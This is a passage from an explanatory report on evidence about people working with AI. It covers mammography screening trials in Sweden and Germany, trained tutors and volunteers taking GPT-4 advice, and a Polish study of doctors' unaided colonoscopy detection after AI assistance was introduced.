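The first difference was statistically significant. The second, a fall of 12%, was not, because the plausible range runs from 35% fewer cancers between screenings to 18% more. The trial's main aim was to show that reading with AI was not much worse. The researchers had set the limit at 20% more such cancers, and the result narrowly met it.

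The published rates imply that screening found roughly 340 cancers in the AI group and 260 in the other, and that about 82 and 93 appeared between screenings. The share found at screening therefore rose mainly because radiologists with AI found more cancers, and only slightly because fewer appeared later. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused symptoms, in which case treating them would do needless harm. But the gain held for invasive cancers, and fewer invasive cancers appeared between screenings in the AI group (75, compared with 89). Later rounds of screening should help settle the question.

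The Swedish trial is compatible with the radiology experiment because the two measured different things. Agarwal and colleagues tested whether each radiologist read better with a prediction, while Gommers and colleagues compared two whole systems. The Swedish AI determined how much human attention each mammogram received, so much of its benefit did not depend on a radiologist weighing its advice correctly. This fits the laboratory finding that combinations of people and AI do better when each has a different part of the task. But the trial had no group whose mammograms were read by AI alone, so it does not show complementarity. It also cannot separate the benefit of sorting from that of help with detection.

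Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, kept the judgements of radiologists and AI separate. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the radiologists did not see the AI's results, and mammograms above a set risk score went to a joint discussion even if no radiologist had flagged them. Radiologists therefore could not copy the AI while reading or ignore it. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports that one radiologist plus the AI found 261 cancers, while two radiologists found 250.

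Results from routine use are similar. In Germany's national programme, a study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, while the share of women called back for further tests was about the same. The study was not randomized, so it is weaker evidence than the Swedish trial, but it covers many more women and everyday conditions.

### Experienced tutors and beginners

Professionals may resist AI advice more than beginners do. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 online volunteers to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective, meaning that it named what the student did well and linked it to effort. After a short lesson on this, everyone judged 20 responses without AI, then 80 with advice from GPT-4 in four different displays. The AI was right 80% of the time. The table averages the results for the four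 displays.

| | Trained tutors | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Right, without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Right, with AI | 71.6% | 75.5% |
| Wrong although the AI was right | 18.1% | 10.8% |
| Wrong when the AI was wrong | 69.6% | 79.6% |

The tutors rejected correct advice more often, but they were also misled less often. The paper's averages (19.5% against 13.1% for rejecting correct advice, and 66.0% against 74.4% for being misled) show smaller gaps because they include the round without AI. Because the AI was usually right, the tutors' caution lost them more correct answers than it gained. If each group responded to a worse AI as it did to this one, the tutors would be more accurate than the other group once the AI was right less than about 58% of the time. Both groups would have done better by copying the AI every time, as would participants in most laboratory studies.

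This is weak evidence about expertise. The tutors were 22 years old on average and did no better than the volunteers without AI, so they may have been more confident without being more skilled at this task. A direct test of whether AI helped one group more than the other found no significant difference. Nobody recorded an answer before the advice appeared, so in some cases of "rejected" advice, the tutors and the AI may simply have reached different views.

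Angelova and colleagues cite similar findings from other professions. Hiring managers who more often overruled a test's recommendations ended up with worse employees, and doctors had no good medical reason for most of their departures from the guidelines on a heart-rhythm disorder. But they also cite a study showing that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they know more. An override can reflect real knowledge, but it is hard for a hospital or court to tell when it does.

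### Colonoscopy after AI arrives

A doctor who has used AI for months may also become worse at working without it. In a colonoscopy, the doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the live video. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists colonoscopy and breast screening as having the strongest evidence of benefit, since researchers have run randomized trials in both.

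In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors' unaided performance at four Polish centres that had introduced AI assistance for colonoscopy. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They still did some without AI after its introduction, and the researchers compared these with colonoscopies from the three months before.

| | Procedures | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
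|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Doctors' unaided detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Lack of practice may explain much of the skill loss in short experiments, but these doctors had done thousands of procedures. If they did lose skill, a more likely explanation is that they had come to rely on the AI's marks to direct their attention.

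The before-and-after design cannot confirm this. No centre went without AI for comparison, so anything else that changed at the same time could explain the fall. Critics pointed out that the number of colonoscopies also rose, from 795 to 1,382 in three months, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The third row of the table adds to the doubt, because even with AI, doctors found adenomas less often than they had before it arrived, although randomized trials suggest that AI raises detection. Either the doctors' skill fell so far that the AI could not make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas. A stronger study would introduce AI at the centres in random order and follow the doctors for a year or more.

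Regularly performing procedures without AI might protect doctors' skill, but based on the Polish figures, they would miss adenomas in about 29 more of every 1,000 people they examined that way.
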